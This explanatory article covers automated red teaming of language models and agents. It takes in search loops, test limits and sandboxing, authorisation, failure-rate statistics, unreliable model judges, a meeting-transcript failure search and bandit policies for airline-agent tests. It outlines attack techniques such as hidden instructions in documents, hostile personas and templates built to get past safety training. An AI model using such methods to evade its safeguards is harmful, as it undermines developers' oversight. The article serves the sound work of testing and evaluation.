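# Bounded adversarial search for failures in language-model systems, and the limits of offline and live testing

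## What a bounded adversarial search is, and how offline and live tests differ

A bounded adversarial search is an automated search for inputs that make a language-model system fail, within limits the tester declares beforehand. The system may be a bare language model, which takes text and returns text, or an agent, which is a model that can also call tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line. Developers and outside researchers run these searches because nobody can list in advance every input that might make such a system fail. A system that passes a fixed list of test questions may still fail when one of them is reworded.

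Most researchers call the practice automated red teaming, after the "red teams" that play the attacker in military planning and computer security. Others call much the same procedure failure discovery, automated probing or adaptive evaluation.

### The search loop

A search needs a target (the model or system under test), a source of probes (a probe is one test input, or one short interaction) and a judge, which is the program, model or person that decides whether a response counts as a failure. It then repeats five steps:

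1. Propose a probe.
2. Send it to the target.
3. Let the judge score the response.
4. Use that score, together with the earlier ones, to choose the next probe.
5. Stop on reaching a limit; otherwise begin again.

*Value Probes* (2026) traces the arrangement back to Perez and colleagues in 2022, who had one language model write test prompts and a classifier flag the target's bad replies. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, put the loop into symbols. After t probes the tester holds a history H_t of probes and verdicts, and draws the next probe x from a rule π that may depend on all of it:

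x_(t+1) ~ π( · | H_t ), with at most T_max probes in all.

A fixed benchmark is the special case in which π ignores the history.

Without constraints, a loop of this kind tends to find one successful attack and then produce many variations of it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the task as a constrained search. The set of probes must stay within a maximum size, meet a minimum level of diversity, and trigger failures in a minimum share of the threat categories. The last requirement works better as a goal than as a constraint, because if the minimum share is set to 100%, no set of probes can meet it when the target has no failures in some category.

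*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system built at Microsoft Research and follows one run of 99 probes. The first 12 probes each covered a different category of risk, and the target handled them all. It first failed on probe 13, so a test limited to those 12 probes would have found no failures. Of the remaining 87 probes, 58 went to the two categories where the target had proved weakest.

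The judge matters more here than in an ordinary test, because its scores also guide the search. Huang and colleagues use a program that compares the answer with a known correct one, while Zhang and colleagues use a language model. In one of their experiments, GPT-5.5 wrote the probes and Kimi K2.6 was the target throughout. The measured failure rate was 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge and 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These were separate runs, so the gap reflects both how strict each judge was and where its scores led the search. The difference in searches probably accounts for much of the gap, because when six language models re-marked 282 finished cases from another run, they agreed with the original pass or fail 98.9% of the time. However, the six models may make the same mistakes as the original judge, which was also a language model.

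### Six limits, written and enforced

Six limits turn an open-ended search into a bounded one.

| Limit | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input space | Which probes the search may send | Only questions with a checkable answer |
| Permitted actions | What the target may do in response | Read and send mail in an invented mailbox, but run no commands |
| Budget | The most that the search may spend | 1,000 probes |
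| List of targets | Which systems may receive probes | One named version of one model |
| Side effects | What may have changed when the run ends | Nothing outside the test machine |
| Stopping rule | Which condition ends the run | The first attempt to contact an address that is not on the list |

A search budget needs a unit, such as rounds or model calls. Zhang and colleagues allow 1,000 rounds for a run on a text-only target. Each round calls three models (one to write the probe, one to answer it, and one to judge the answer), so a run that uses all of them makes about 3,000 model calls before any retries.

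Wei and colleagues end a search when it has used up its prompts or when further prompts add little coverage. This rule is sensible on a closed test machine. On a system in real use, it would keep the search going while it was succeeding, which is when the search does the most damage, so the rule there also has to account for side effects.

Any of the six limits can be written in a document or enforced by the test environment. For example, "Do not contact outside systems" is a written limit if it appears in the test plan or the agent's instructions, and an enforced limit if the machine has no route to the outside. The difference is especially important in an adversarial search, because the search selects for probes that lead the target to disregard its instructions. Since the search is testing whether those instructions hold, the tester cannot also rely on them as a safeguard.

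UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, classifies a test's isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use and whether it may execute code), host (whether it could escape into or damage the machine that runs the test) and network (which outside systems it can reach). *Running Evals*, a page in the manual for UK AISI's testing software Inspect, lists enforceable budget limits on time, messages, tokens and cost, and an option to end tasks early based on earlier scores.

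An enforced limit still bounds only what the software measures. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* gives the example of a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must retrieve hidden data from a practice machine. The model gets ten minutes of working time per task, with thirty minutes of clock time as a backstop. Working time excludes waiting, and UK AISI's *inspect ai.util* reference page warns that it doesn't count work done by a parallel tool or a second agent during a wait. The clock-time limit does include that period. Neither limit restricts what the agent sends over the network before time runs out.

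### Offline tests, live tests and the case between them

A test fixture is a prepared, resettable test environment with invented data and simulated tools. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* describes the usual arrangement, in which tools execute code in an isolated environment and the software can set up fresh files for each task. In Zhang and colleagues' fixture, simulated tools for files, web access, email, shell commands and databases record each call and return a fixed reply. A planted marker shows whether the agent has obeyed an instruction hidden in a document. If the agent tries to delete a database, the fixture logs the attempt without deleting anything.

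The drawback is that the fixture always returns the same responses, whereas real mail servers return errors and real colleagues write back with questions. Because an agent's later actions depend on the replies to its earlier ones, the longer a simulated interaction runs, the further it can drift from what would have happened with real systems and people.

An offline test's actions cannot reach people or systems outside the fixture, because enforced limits prevent it. A live test acts on real people or on a system in real use. If the connection is open, a test is live even if its designers believe it is sealed off, as the operators of several evaluations found out in 2026.

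A common arrangement falls between offline and live testing. The tools and data are simulated, but the target is a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and answers requests over the internet. Zhang and colleagues tested this way. Their simulated tools never touch a real mailbox or network, but their seven targets include closed commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, that testers can reach only through a hosted service. Nothing reaches third parties, but the provider receives thousands of deliberately hostile requests, which take up capacity on its machines and may look exactly like abuse. The test is therefore offline as far as the tools are concerned, but it still uses the provider's live service and is subject to the provider's terms. Testers can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Wei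 and colleagues targeted one such model, GPT-OSS-20B.

### Authorisation and consent

Where a test runs does not determine whether it is authorised. If a company hires a security firm to attack the company's customer-service agent while customers are using it, the test is live and authorised. If a researcher uses a well-built fixture to send attack prompts to a hosted model whose provider forbids them, the test affects no third party but is unauthorised.

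Authorisation is permission to test a system, from someone entitled to give it. In practice it comes with a scope, a written list of the targets, actions and data that the test may involve, and it cannot exceed the rights of the person who signs it. Consent is agreement to the test by the owners and people it affects. The company in the example can authorise an attack on its own agent, but it cannot consent on a customer's behalf to the false invoice that the agent might send her. Conversely, volunteers may consent to receive an agent's misleading messages even though the firm whose platform carries them has not authorised the test.

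Whether a test is isolated is a separate question from whether it is permitted. A fixture that replays recorded conversations cannot reach the people who spoke in them, but it does use their words, and they may have views about that. An authorised test on a connected machine can still affect systems whose owners have never heard of it.

### What a budget can show

Suppose that a tester draws probes at random from a fixed pool, and that each one fails with probability p, independently of the others. One probe passes with probability 1 − p, and N in a row pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

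1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p = 0.002, or one failure in 500 probes on average, 500 probes have about a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 1,500 probes. Only failures that the judge catches count toward p, so if the judge misses half of all failures, p halves and the chance with 500 probes falls to about 39%.

The formula also gives an upper bound on p when the search finds no failures. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which all N probes would pass 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, if 300 independent random probes find no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%.

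*R-BED* (2026) gives the exact number of failure-free trials needed to bound the failure rate: 29 for a rate below 10%, 299 for below 1% and 2,995 for below 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. Small samples give only loose bounds. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false detections among 20 components in a control condition, and so claims only that the rate is below 13.9%, not that it is zero. Even a 1% bound allows up to 10,000 failures a day in a system that handles a million conversations daily.

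Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a clean result would mislead on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that truly fails once in a thousand prompts would show no failures 59.4% of the time, and one that fails once in a hundred would show none 0.5% of the time. Kaur concludes that such tests are good evidence about common failures but very poor evidence about rare ones, which seems right when the prompts are independent.

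Many prompts are not independent, because test writers often produce them in families from one template, and a target that passes one member of a family will probably pass the others. Kaur applies a standard correction for this. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 between members, a test's effective size is about 29% of its nominal size. Three hundred probes then count as about 88 independent ones, and the 1% bound rises to about 3.4%. Kaur treats substituting the effective size into the bound as only a first approximation.

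Choosing probes adaptively is a bigger problem for the formula than using template families. The formula for N probes multiplies the same factor, 1 − p, N times, but an adaptive search has no single p. The correct expression is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N), where p_t is the chance that probe t fails given that all earlier probes passed. Nobody knows these probabilities beforehand. They may rise as the search detects a weakness, or drop towards zero while it keeps testing a subject that the target handles well.

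The rule of three fails here because it assumes sampling from a fixed pool, which an adaptive search does not do. If a model safely handles three hundred rewordings of a single request, that is evidence only about that request. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Kimi K2.6 as target, replaying stored test prompts unchanged produced no failures under two of the seven judges. Adaptive runs that started from the same family of stored cases had failure rates between 9% and 74% under those two judges. That family has 76 cases, so even if they were a random sample, zero failures would only have bounded the failure rate at about 4%, and only for similar prompts. The adaptive rates are no better as estimates of everyday risk, because the search was designed to find failures. Zhang and colleagues say that their rates describe what the search discovered, not how often failures occur in deployment.

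An adaptive search that finds no failures is still some evidence that a model is acceptable. Kaur proposes treating the whole campaign as one trial, however many probes it contains. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A campaign that finds nothing is then nine times likelier with the acceptable model. To distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 prompts from 1 in 2,000 with equally strong evidence, a passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure. If the campaign would break the acceptable model 85% of the time, the factor of nine falls to 1.5. To measure how often a campaign breaks an unsafe model, the tester needs a reference model already known to be unsafe, and according to Kaur almost no laboratory publishes the result of such a check.

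Testers can choose tests adaptively and keep a statistical guarantee, but only under strict conditions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. The bound holds no matter how often the tester checks it or when the tester stops. The rule of three lacks this property. For example, if a tester runs a 300-probe test ten times on a system with a true failure rate of 1%, the chance of getting at least one clean run is about 40%, and the tester could report only that run.

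Li and colleagues allow the tester to favour some tasks over others, provided that each result is weighted by the task's probability in real use divided by the probability that the tester picks it. If the tester picks a task ten times as often as users bring it, a failure on that task counts for a tenth as much. Both probabilities must be known, and the ratio must have a ceiling, which the tester can guarantee by drawing a fixed share of the tests from ordinary use. A search that only decides which category to sample next could meet these conditions. When a language model writes each probe afresh, nobody can say how likely the model or a user was to produce that exact text. The method also needs many tests. On a collection of real coding sessions, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

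A tester who wants both a list of failures and a failure rate therefore does best to split the budget between an adaptive search for the list and a separate random sample for the rate.

Even a perfectly random sample can bound the failure rate only under the conditions it was drawn from. To show this, Kaur supposes that a system fails only on one class of inputs, which makes up a millionth of the test pool but half of real use. A test of any practical size would probably find no failures, yet half of all real uses would fail. Kaur also compared AdvBench and a second public collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that prompts within the collections resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, though, so the collections may still be close to what real attackers send.

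For an offline test, the conditions include everything that the fixture replaces. A failure may depend on an error message that the simulated mail server never returns, or on a person's answer to an email. It may also depend on whether the model classifies the situation as a test, since this can change its behavior. Running more probes inside the fixture does not sample any of these conditions, so a larger budget lowers the bound only for the fixture. To draw conclusions about the live system, the tester needs either a reason to believe that it behaves like the fixture in the relevant respects, or observations of the live system.

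## Searching recorded meetings for an assistant's wrong answers

Before 2022, testers mostly relied on people to write questions that might make a chatbot fail. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write them instead. The model was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the chatbot being tested was also built on Gopher. Prompted with the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, Gopher wrote half a million different questions. A smaller Gopher model, trained on conversations in which people had provoked chatbots, then classified each of the chatbot's answers as offensive or not. It flagged 18,444 answers, or 3.7%, as offensive.

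That first batch used no feedback. For later batches, Perez and colleagues used the classifier's scores to shape the questions, in one case by training the generator with a reward for questions that drew offensive answers. The share of answers flagged as offensive rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so reliably.

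The classifier correctly labeled 84.5% of the conversations in a standard dataset, so some of the 18,444 answers were probably harmless. Perez and colleagues warned that a classifier with many false positives can only supply candidates, which people or other classifiers must then confirm. They avoided much of this problem when they looked for leaked training data, because a program searched the answers for any run of 13 words that also appeared in the training text. It found 1,709 cases.

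### A search over meeting transcripts

Meeting assistants answer questions about a meeting from its transcript. Checking their answers is harder than matching 13 words but easier than deciding what is offensive, because there is a record to compare them with. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, built a search at Microsoft for answers that the transcript does not support or that leave out something important. The questions are ones that a participant might plausibly ask, so the search is adversarial only in how it chooses them. It has five components:

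1. The Planner decides what kinds of question to try next. It sorts them by the reasoning they require, such as recalling who made a proposal or putting events in order.
2. The Generator reads the transcript and turns each of the Planner's instructions into a question about a particular passage.
3. Self-Verify rejects questions that the transcript cannot answer, that ask for opinions or speculation, or that sound like an exam. The Generator then gets one chance to replace the question.
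4. The assistant, which is the target, receives the transcript and the question and writes an answer.
5. The judge, named MARC, scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness (whether the transcript supports every claim) and for completeness (whether the answer covers everything relevant). A score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure.

A run lasts 20 rounds of up to ten questions each, for a maximum of 200 questions per transcript. After each round, the Planner receives the questions, their scores and a scoreboard showing how often the search has tried each kind of question and how often that kind has produced a failure. A near miss counts as half a failure, and rarely tried kinds get a bonus. The Planner also keeps notes from one round to the next. It can then explore a new kind of question, repeat a productive kind elsewhere in the transcript, or change direction.

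Suppose someone in a meeting says "maybe Ana could look at the battery". Asked about next steps, the assistant answers that Ana will report on the battery by Friday. MARC gives this answer a 2 for faithfulness because nobody assigned the task or mentioned Friday. Since the assistant failed a question about action items, the Planner requests more of them about other parts of the meeting. If the assistant passes those, the first failure was probably a one-off, and the Planner moves on.

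Khairy and colleagues restrict what each component can see. The Planner never receives the transcript, so a striking passage cannot dominate its choice of questions. MARC gets only the transcript, the question and the answer. If it were also told that the Planner had chosen the question to probe a suspected weakness, it might be more likely to find fault.

Some failures are easier to confirm from the transcript than others. About 16% credited a statement to the wrong speaker, which anyone can check by finding the line. The largest group, at 27%, were confident paraphrases of vague remarks. The judge has to decide how much a phrase like "too great" can reasonably mean, and two careful readers might disagree.

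Nothing in the test can act on the outside world, because the assistant only receives and returns text, and only the judge reads its answers. If the assistant invents a deadline, the test records it in a data file, whereas in an office the error might lead a colleague to do unnecessary work. The search does call hosted models, but ordinary questions about a meeting do not look like abuse to a provider.

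This arrangement is safe because it tests something simpler than a working product: a language model given a transcript and told to stick to it. A commercial assistant may have to work from a transcript full of speech-recognition errors, or may search a long meeting for relevant passages before it answers. The failure rates do not include mistakes that arise in speech recognition or search.

### What the search found

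The 20 transcripts came from QMSum, a public research collection. Six were product-design meetings staged with assigned roles, six were real meetings of research groups, and eight were parliamentary sessions. Khairy and colleagues ran the search separately against three OpenAI models. MARC flagged 5.2% of the answers from GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% from GPT-4.1 and 15.3% from GPT-4.1-mini. After removing duplicates, they published 1,047 failures and 1,962 good answers to demanding questions as a benchmark named MeetingProbe.

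To find out which parts of the search mattered, they ran six versions of it on five of the transcripts, three times each, with the same judge and the same budget of 200 probes.

| Version of the search | Answers flagged | p-value against the full search | Tokens per flagged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 7.1% | – | 2.14 million |
| One question per round, 200 rounds | 6.5% | 0.379 | 3.05 million |
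| No scoreboard | 6.2% | 0.238 | 2.27 million |
| Judge scores faithfulness only | 5.2% | 0.004 | 3.86 million |
| All 200 questions written at once | 4.5% | 0.001 | 3.93 million |
| No Planner, kinds of question chosen at random | 2.9% | 0.006 | 5.27 million |

Khairy and colleagues report that the full search finds 2.5 times as many failures per probe as random probing, and that the Planner contributes 4.2 percentage points. Both figures compare the same two rates, 7.1% for the full search and 2.9% for random probing. In a run of 200 probes, that means about 14 flagged answers instead of 6. Five transcripts are a small sample, but the full search did better on every one. Both versions found fewer than one flagged answer in the first round, and the full search found more in later rounds, as expected if the feedback is responsible.

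Random probing is a weak baseline, though. Asking a model for all 200 questions at once, without feedback, produced a failure rate of 4.5%. The full search's rate was about 1.6 times as high. The simpler method also took 6 minutes to run instead of 35, although the failures it found were milder.

Khairy and colleagues then put the failed questions to the other models, and added two from outside OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. MARC flagged all five models' answers on 124 of the 1,047 questions, or 11.8%. Five flags are much stronger evidence of a real failure than one, since random judging errors would rarely affect all five answers to the same question. But the same judge marked all five answers against the same passage, so a question whose correct answer is open to dispute would also be flagged five times. These 124 questions are a good place to start for anyone who has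 time to check only some of the failures by hand.

The comparison between the five models is less reliable. Khairy and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 fails on 58.5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 48.2%, which makes DeepSeek look better. But GPT-4.1's figure matches the published counts only if the 349 questions it had originally failed were all counted as failures again without a second attempt. On the questions that the other two OpenAI models had failed, GPT-4.1 failed about 38% and DeepSeek about 47%, so DeepSeek did worse. Putting each question to the original model again would have made the comparison fairer and shown how many of the failures recur.

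### How far to trust the judge

The Planner, the Generator, Self-Verify and MARC all run on GPT-5.2, and one of the targets, GPT-5.2-chat, belongs to the same family. Khairy and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with using only English transcripts and OpenAI targets. If the judge misreads a passage the same way the target does, it passes the wrong answer, which would make GPT-5.2-chat look better than it is.

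They checked MARC in two ways. First, they took 30 questions about six meetings that they had not used to tune it, and had models write a good, a thin and a deliberately spoiled answer to each. Three judges running on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from a different developer, rated the 90 answers blind. If those ratings are right, 85% of the answers MARC flagged were real failures, and it caught 81% of the real failures. Second, they planted one factual error in each of 239 answers that MARC had passed. MARC flagged 219 of them, or 91.6%. It caught every timing error but only 44 of 56 altered numbers. This check measures how many failures MARC misses, but not how often it flags correct answers.

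The 85% figure does not apply to the search itself. If only the 30 spoiled answers in the first check were real failures, MARC caught about 24 of them and wrongly flagged about 4 of the other 60, or 7%. If some of the thin answers were also failures, the wrongly flagged share is higher. But in the search against GPT-5.2-chat, MARC flagged only 5.2% of all answers, right and wrong, so its false-positive rate there must be lower than in the check, though nobody has measured it.

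Even a low rate of false flags matters when real failures are rare. In an invented example, an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 30 wrong. Its judge catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 3% of correct ones. The judge therefore flags 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 29 of the 970 correct ones. The search reports 53 failures, and more than half of them are correct answers.

The same judge would look excellent on a test set in which half the answers were wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 400 wrong ones and 15 correct ones, so 96% of its flags would be right. A judge's precision depends on how common failures are, so it will be much higher on a test set full of failures than in a search that seldom finds one.

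A tester can correct for this by estimating the judge's two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does so with a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have marked. Let s be the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, f the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags, and π the true failure rate. The judge then flags a share r of all answers, where

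r = sπ + f(1 − π), and so π = (r − f) / (s − f).

In the example this gives (0.053 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 3%, which is the true rate. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, f. If the tester took f to be 2%, the estimate would be 4.2%, and with an f of 4% it would be 1.7%. Measuring an f of 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 correct answers marked by people, while MARC's held-out check had 90 answers in total.

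One calibration set may not suit every target. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to justify any calibration shared between models, because a judge may be stricter with one model's answers than with another's. GPT models wrote all the answers in MARC's held-out check, so the check gives little information about how MARC treats answers from DeepSeek or Llama.

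An adaptive search can also raise the false-positive rate, because it counts the judge's mistakes as successes. Suppose the judge in the example wrongly flags 15% of correct answers about who spoke first. Those questions will look like a weakness of the assistant, so the search will include more of them, and the false-positive rate for the whole run will rise above 3%.

This could make the Planner's measured advantage too small or too large. If false positives added two percentage points to the rate of flagged answers both with and without the Planner, the real failure rates would be 5.1% with it and 0.9% without it, and its advantage would be much larger than 2.5 times. If the Planner had learned which questions lead MARC to flag correct answers, its real advantage would be smaller. People could settle this by marking a sample of flagged answers from each version.

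There is evidence that other searches collect false positives. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit of safety judges, people labelled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance. One attack method tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it looked like the strongest attack before the researchers corrected for false positives, and the weakest afterwards. The audited replies had all been flagged as harmful already, so they are harder to judge than a plain refusal. Harm is also a vaguer standard than agreement with a transcript, so MARC probably does better than these judges.

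### Confirming failures

One way to confirm a failure is to ask several judges. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, starts from 45 seed prompts, 15 each for reasoning, following instructions and using simulated tools. Each seed comes with a written specification of correct behaviour. In every round, the search alters the seed with one of five mutation operators:

- rephrasing it
- adding a misleading constraint
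- presenting the task through a hostile persona
- adding requirements that conflict
- wrapping it in a template designed to get past a model's safety training

The search usually picks the operator that has worked best for that category, and one time in five it picks at random. Three language models then judge the target's response. If they disagree, a fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, breaks the tie. Each seed gets at most five rounds.

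All 45 seeds produced a confirmed failure. This was expected, because Khandelwal had deliberately chosen a weak target, Llama 3.1 8B. But it makes the experiment a poor test of the panel, because the judges saw almost no correct responses and so had little chance to show that they could recognise one. Agreement between the judges is not informative either. One judge failed 44 of the 45 responses and another failed 42, and at those rates they would agree about 91% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated.

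The judges were not fully independent of the search. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the first altered prompt for each seed and was also on the judging panel, while GPT-4o-mini wrote prompts in later rounds and also broke the panel's ties. A model that misreads a requirement when writing a prompt may well misread it again when judging the response.

The specifications are a bigger concern. Khandelwal acknowledges that no independent human rater checked them. They also stay the same when the operators change the prompt. If an operator adds a conflicting requirement, a response that follows the new wording may break the old specification, and all three judges would be right to report a violation. One published seed asks for a summary in exactly three sentences and also for a detailed explanation. The target wrote several paragraphs. Two judges failed the response, one passed it, and the tiebreaker failed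 it. A short program could have counted the sentences. More judges would not resolve the main question of whether a request that contradicts itself is a fair test.

Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that for several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but their verdicts did not match the human labels.

The audit recommends collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. That helps with random errors, and asking the same model the same question again shows whether a failure recurs. Neither step removes errors the judge makes every time, so someone still has to check the flagged answers against the transcript. In the invented example, this means checking 53 answers to remove 29 false alarms.

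Finding the failures that the judge missed takes much more work. In the same example, six wrong answers remain among the 947 that passed, so a random sample of 100 passing answers would contain, on average, fewer than one wrong answer.

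## How a fixed budget is divided among possible tests

In the meeting search, the Planner used a scoreboard of earlier results to help choose which kinds of question to try next. Such a rule is hard to evaluate because nobody knows what the unsent probes would have found. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, avoided this problem by running all the tests in advance. They could then replay the results under different rules and see how much they would have found with each one on a smaller budget.

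### Replaying 824 runs of an airline agent

Fifty of the 70 tasks came from the airline section of τ-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, and the other 20 were added. The tasks included looking up reservations, changing flights and taking payments. GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. Each task had 6 to 17 logged runs, because the same agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. A run counted as a failure if the agent's actions and the final state of the simulated system did not match a reference solution.

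In the replay, a policy (the rule for choosing the next test) picks a task, and the program reveals the outcome of one of that task's logged runs. The policy then picks again, using all the outcomes it has seen so far. No logged run comes up twice in a replay. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed every policy once on each of the same 30 shuffles of the logs. The method assumes that a run's outcome does not depend on when the run takes place, which is reasonable if the fixture resets between runs.

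Some failures matter more than others, so each task has a fixed impact score:

- 5 if it calls for an irreversible action
- 4 if it changes a record and also involves a payment or needs the customer's confirmation
- 3 if it changes a record without either of these
- 1 if it only looks up information

A policy earns these points for every failed run it finds, so one failed irreversible action counts as much as five failed lookups. The maximum total is the score of a selector that is given every outcome in advance and picks the failures worth the most points. The table gives each policy's total as a percentage of that maximum.

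| Policy | How it picks the next task | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Goes round all the tasks in a fixed order | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Random | Picks any task that has runs left | 23.9% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 82.4% |
| Failure rate | Usually takes the highest failure rate so far; one time in ten, picks at random | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
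| Risk-aware | Does the same with failure rate times impact | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible failure rate for each task and multiplies it by impact | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Contextual Thompson sampling | Also predicts failures from the task description | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 runs, the four adaptive policies scored between 66% and 86% of the maximum, compared with about 24% for uniform or random choice. The best policy scored 3.5 times as much as uniform choice, partly because it found more failures and partly because those failures were more serious. The published cost figures imply that uniform choice found about 22 failures and contextual Thompson sampling about 44. The average failure was worth 2.9 points under uniform choice and 4.9 under contextual Thompson sampling, so nearly all of the 44 must have come from tasks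 with an irreversible action.

Roughly 42% of all runs in these logs failed, so an adaptive policy gets useful feedback almost at once. If failures were very rare, a 50-run test would probably include none, and the policy would have little information beyond the impact scores.

The score also counts repeated failures on the same task. If the agent fails the same cancellation task ten times, the policy earns 50 points, although a developer may learn little after the second or third failure. Each task had about 12 logged runs on average, so 44 failures could come from as few as four tasks. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

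The adaptive policies' advantage shrinks at larger budgets because fewer logged runs are left to choose from. A 700-run budget covers 85% of the 824 runs, so even uniform choice finds most of the failures. By then the adaptive policies have used up the runs of every task that ever failed, and the rest of their budget goes to tasks that never did. Contextual Thompson sampling spent 2.2% of a 300-run budget on tasks that never failed, but 23.4% of a 700-run budget.

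This is partly an effect of the replay. In a new evaluation, the tester could rerun a failing task as often as the budget allowed, so an adaptive policy could keep scoring points, mostly for failures the tester already knew about. With plenty of budget left, it would make more sense to measure each task's failure rate accurately.

Of the 70 tasks, 24 never failed, and avoiding them accounts for much of the saving. These tasks are not necessarily safe, because twelve runs of one task without a failure are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 22%. An adaptive policy may abandon such a task after far fewer runs, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a rarely tested task as verified.

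### Thompson sampling, step by step

Choosing among tasks with unknown failure rates is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines and does not know which pays best. If he plays only the machine that has paid best so far, he may miss a better one, but if he plays them all equally, he wastes money on the bad ones. William Thompson published a solution in 1933.

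Thompson sampling represents the plausible failure rates for each task as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. In the plain version, both start at 1, so the curve is flat and all failure rates are equally plausible. Each failure adds 1 to α, and each pass adds 1 to β. The mean is α/(α + β).

The curve narrows as results come in. After one failure and one pass, it is Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 50% and a wide spread. After 50 failures and 50 passes, it is Beta(51, 51), which has the same mean but about 95% of its weight between 40% and 60%.

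Each round has four steps:

1. Draw one random failure rate from each task's distribution.
2. Multiply each draw by the task's impact score.
3. Run the task with the highest product.
4. Update that task's distribution with the result.

This invented example has three categories of test: cancellations (impact 5), rebookings with a payment (impact 4) and lookups (impact 1). All three start at Beta(1, 1), and their draws and products appear in that order.

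| Round | Draws | Draw times impact | Category tested | Result | New distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 1.50, 2.40, 0.90 | Rebooking | Pass | Beta(1, 2), mean 33% |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.70 | 2.75, 1.00, 0.70 | Cancellation | Failure | Beta(2, 1), mean 67% |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.40 | 1.75, 2.00, 0.40 | Rebooking | Failure | Beta(2, 2), mean 50% |
| 4 | 0.80, 0.45, 0.95 | 4.00, 1.80, 0.95 | Cancellation | Failure | Beta(3, 1), mean 75% |

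In round 3, cancellations looked worse on the evidence so far, but the rate drawn for rebookings happened to be higher, so rebookings got another run. The method explores this way because a category's rate is still uncertain after one pass, so its distribution stays wide and sometimes produces a high draw. After 30 passes, high draws would be very rare, and the category would get almost no more of the budget.

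The risk-aware policy explores by picking at random one time in ten, regardless of how many results it already has. This does little harm in a short test, but with 300 runs the policy scored 830 points, compared with 906 for contextual Thompson sampling.

The example also shows how an impact score can leave a category untested. Lookups got no runs. Their product can never exceed 1, so they are chosen only when both other categories draw very low rates. The chance of this was 1 in 60 before the first round and about 1 in 4,700 after round 4. If the agent failed every lookup, this search would probably not reveal it.

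Some of those failures could be serious. For example, an agent that reads one passenger's booking out to another doesn't change any records, so the task would still score 1. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury say a wrong or incomplete impact score could lead a policy to neglect tasks that matter. Setting aside a few runs for every category would reduce that risk and use little of the budget.

The contextual version estimates failure rates for tasks it has not run yet. After each result, it refits a statistical model that predicts failure from 17 features of the task description, such as whether the task involves a payment. It then adds the prediction to the task's Beta distribution as if it were two extra runs, so a few real results outweigh it. If the model predicts a 70% failure rate for an untried task, α rises by 1.4 and β by 0.6, so the task starts at Beta(2.4, 1.6) with a mean of 60%.

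The predictions added 10.9 points at a budget of 50 runs, where scores were about 205, and made no detectable difference beyond 100 runs. The much simpler risk-aware rule reached 82% of the maximum at 50 runs and did slightly better than either version of Thompson sampling at 100. For a short test, most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which tasks matter and continuing to test those that fail.

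All these comparisons come from one agent in one domain. The 30 shuffles reorder the same 824 runs, so the small p-values show only that the ranking does not depend on the order of the logs. Whether the ranking would hold for a customer-support or coding agent is unknown.

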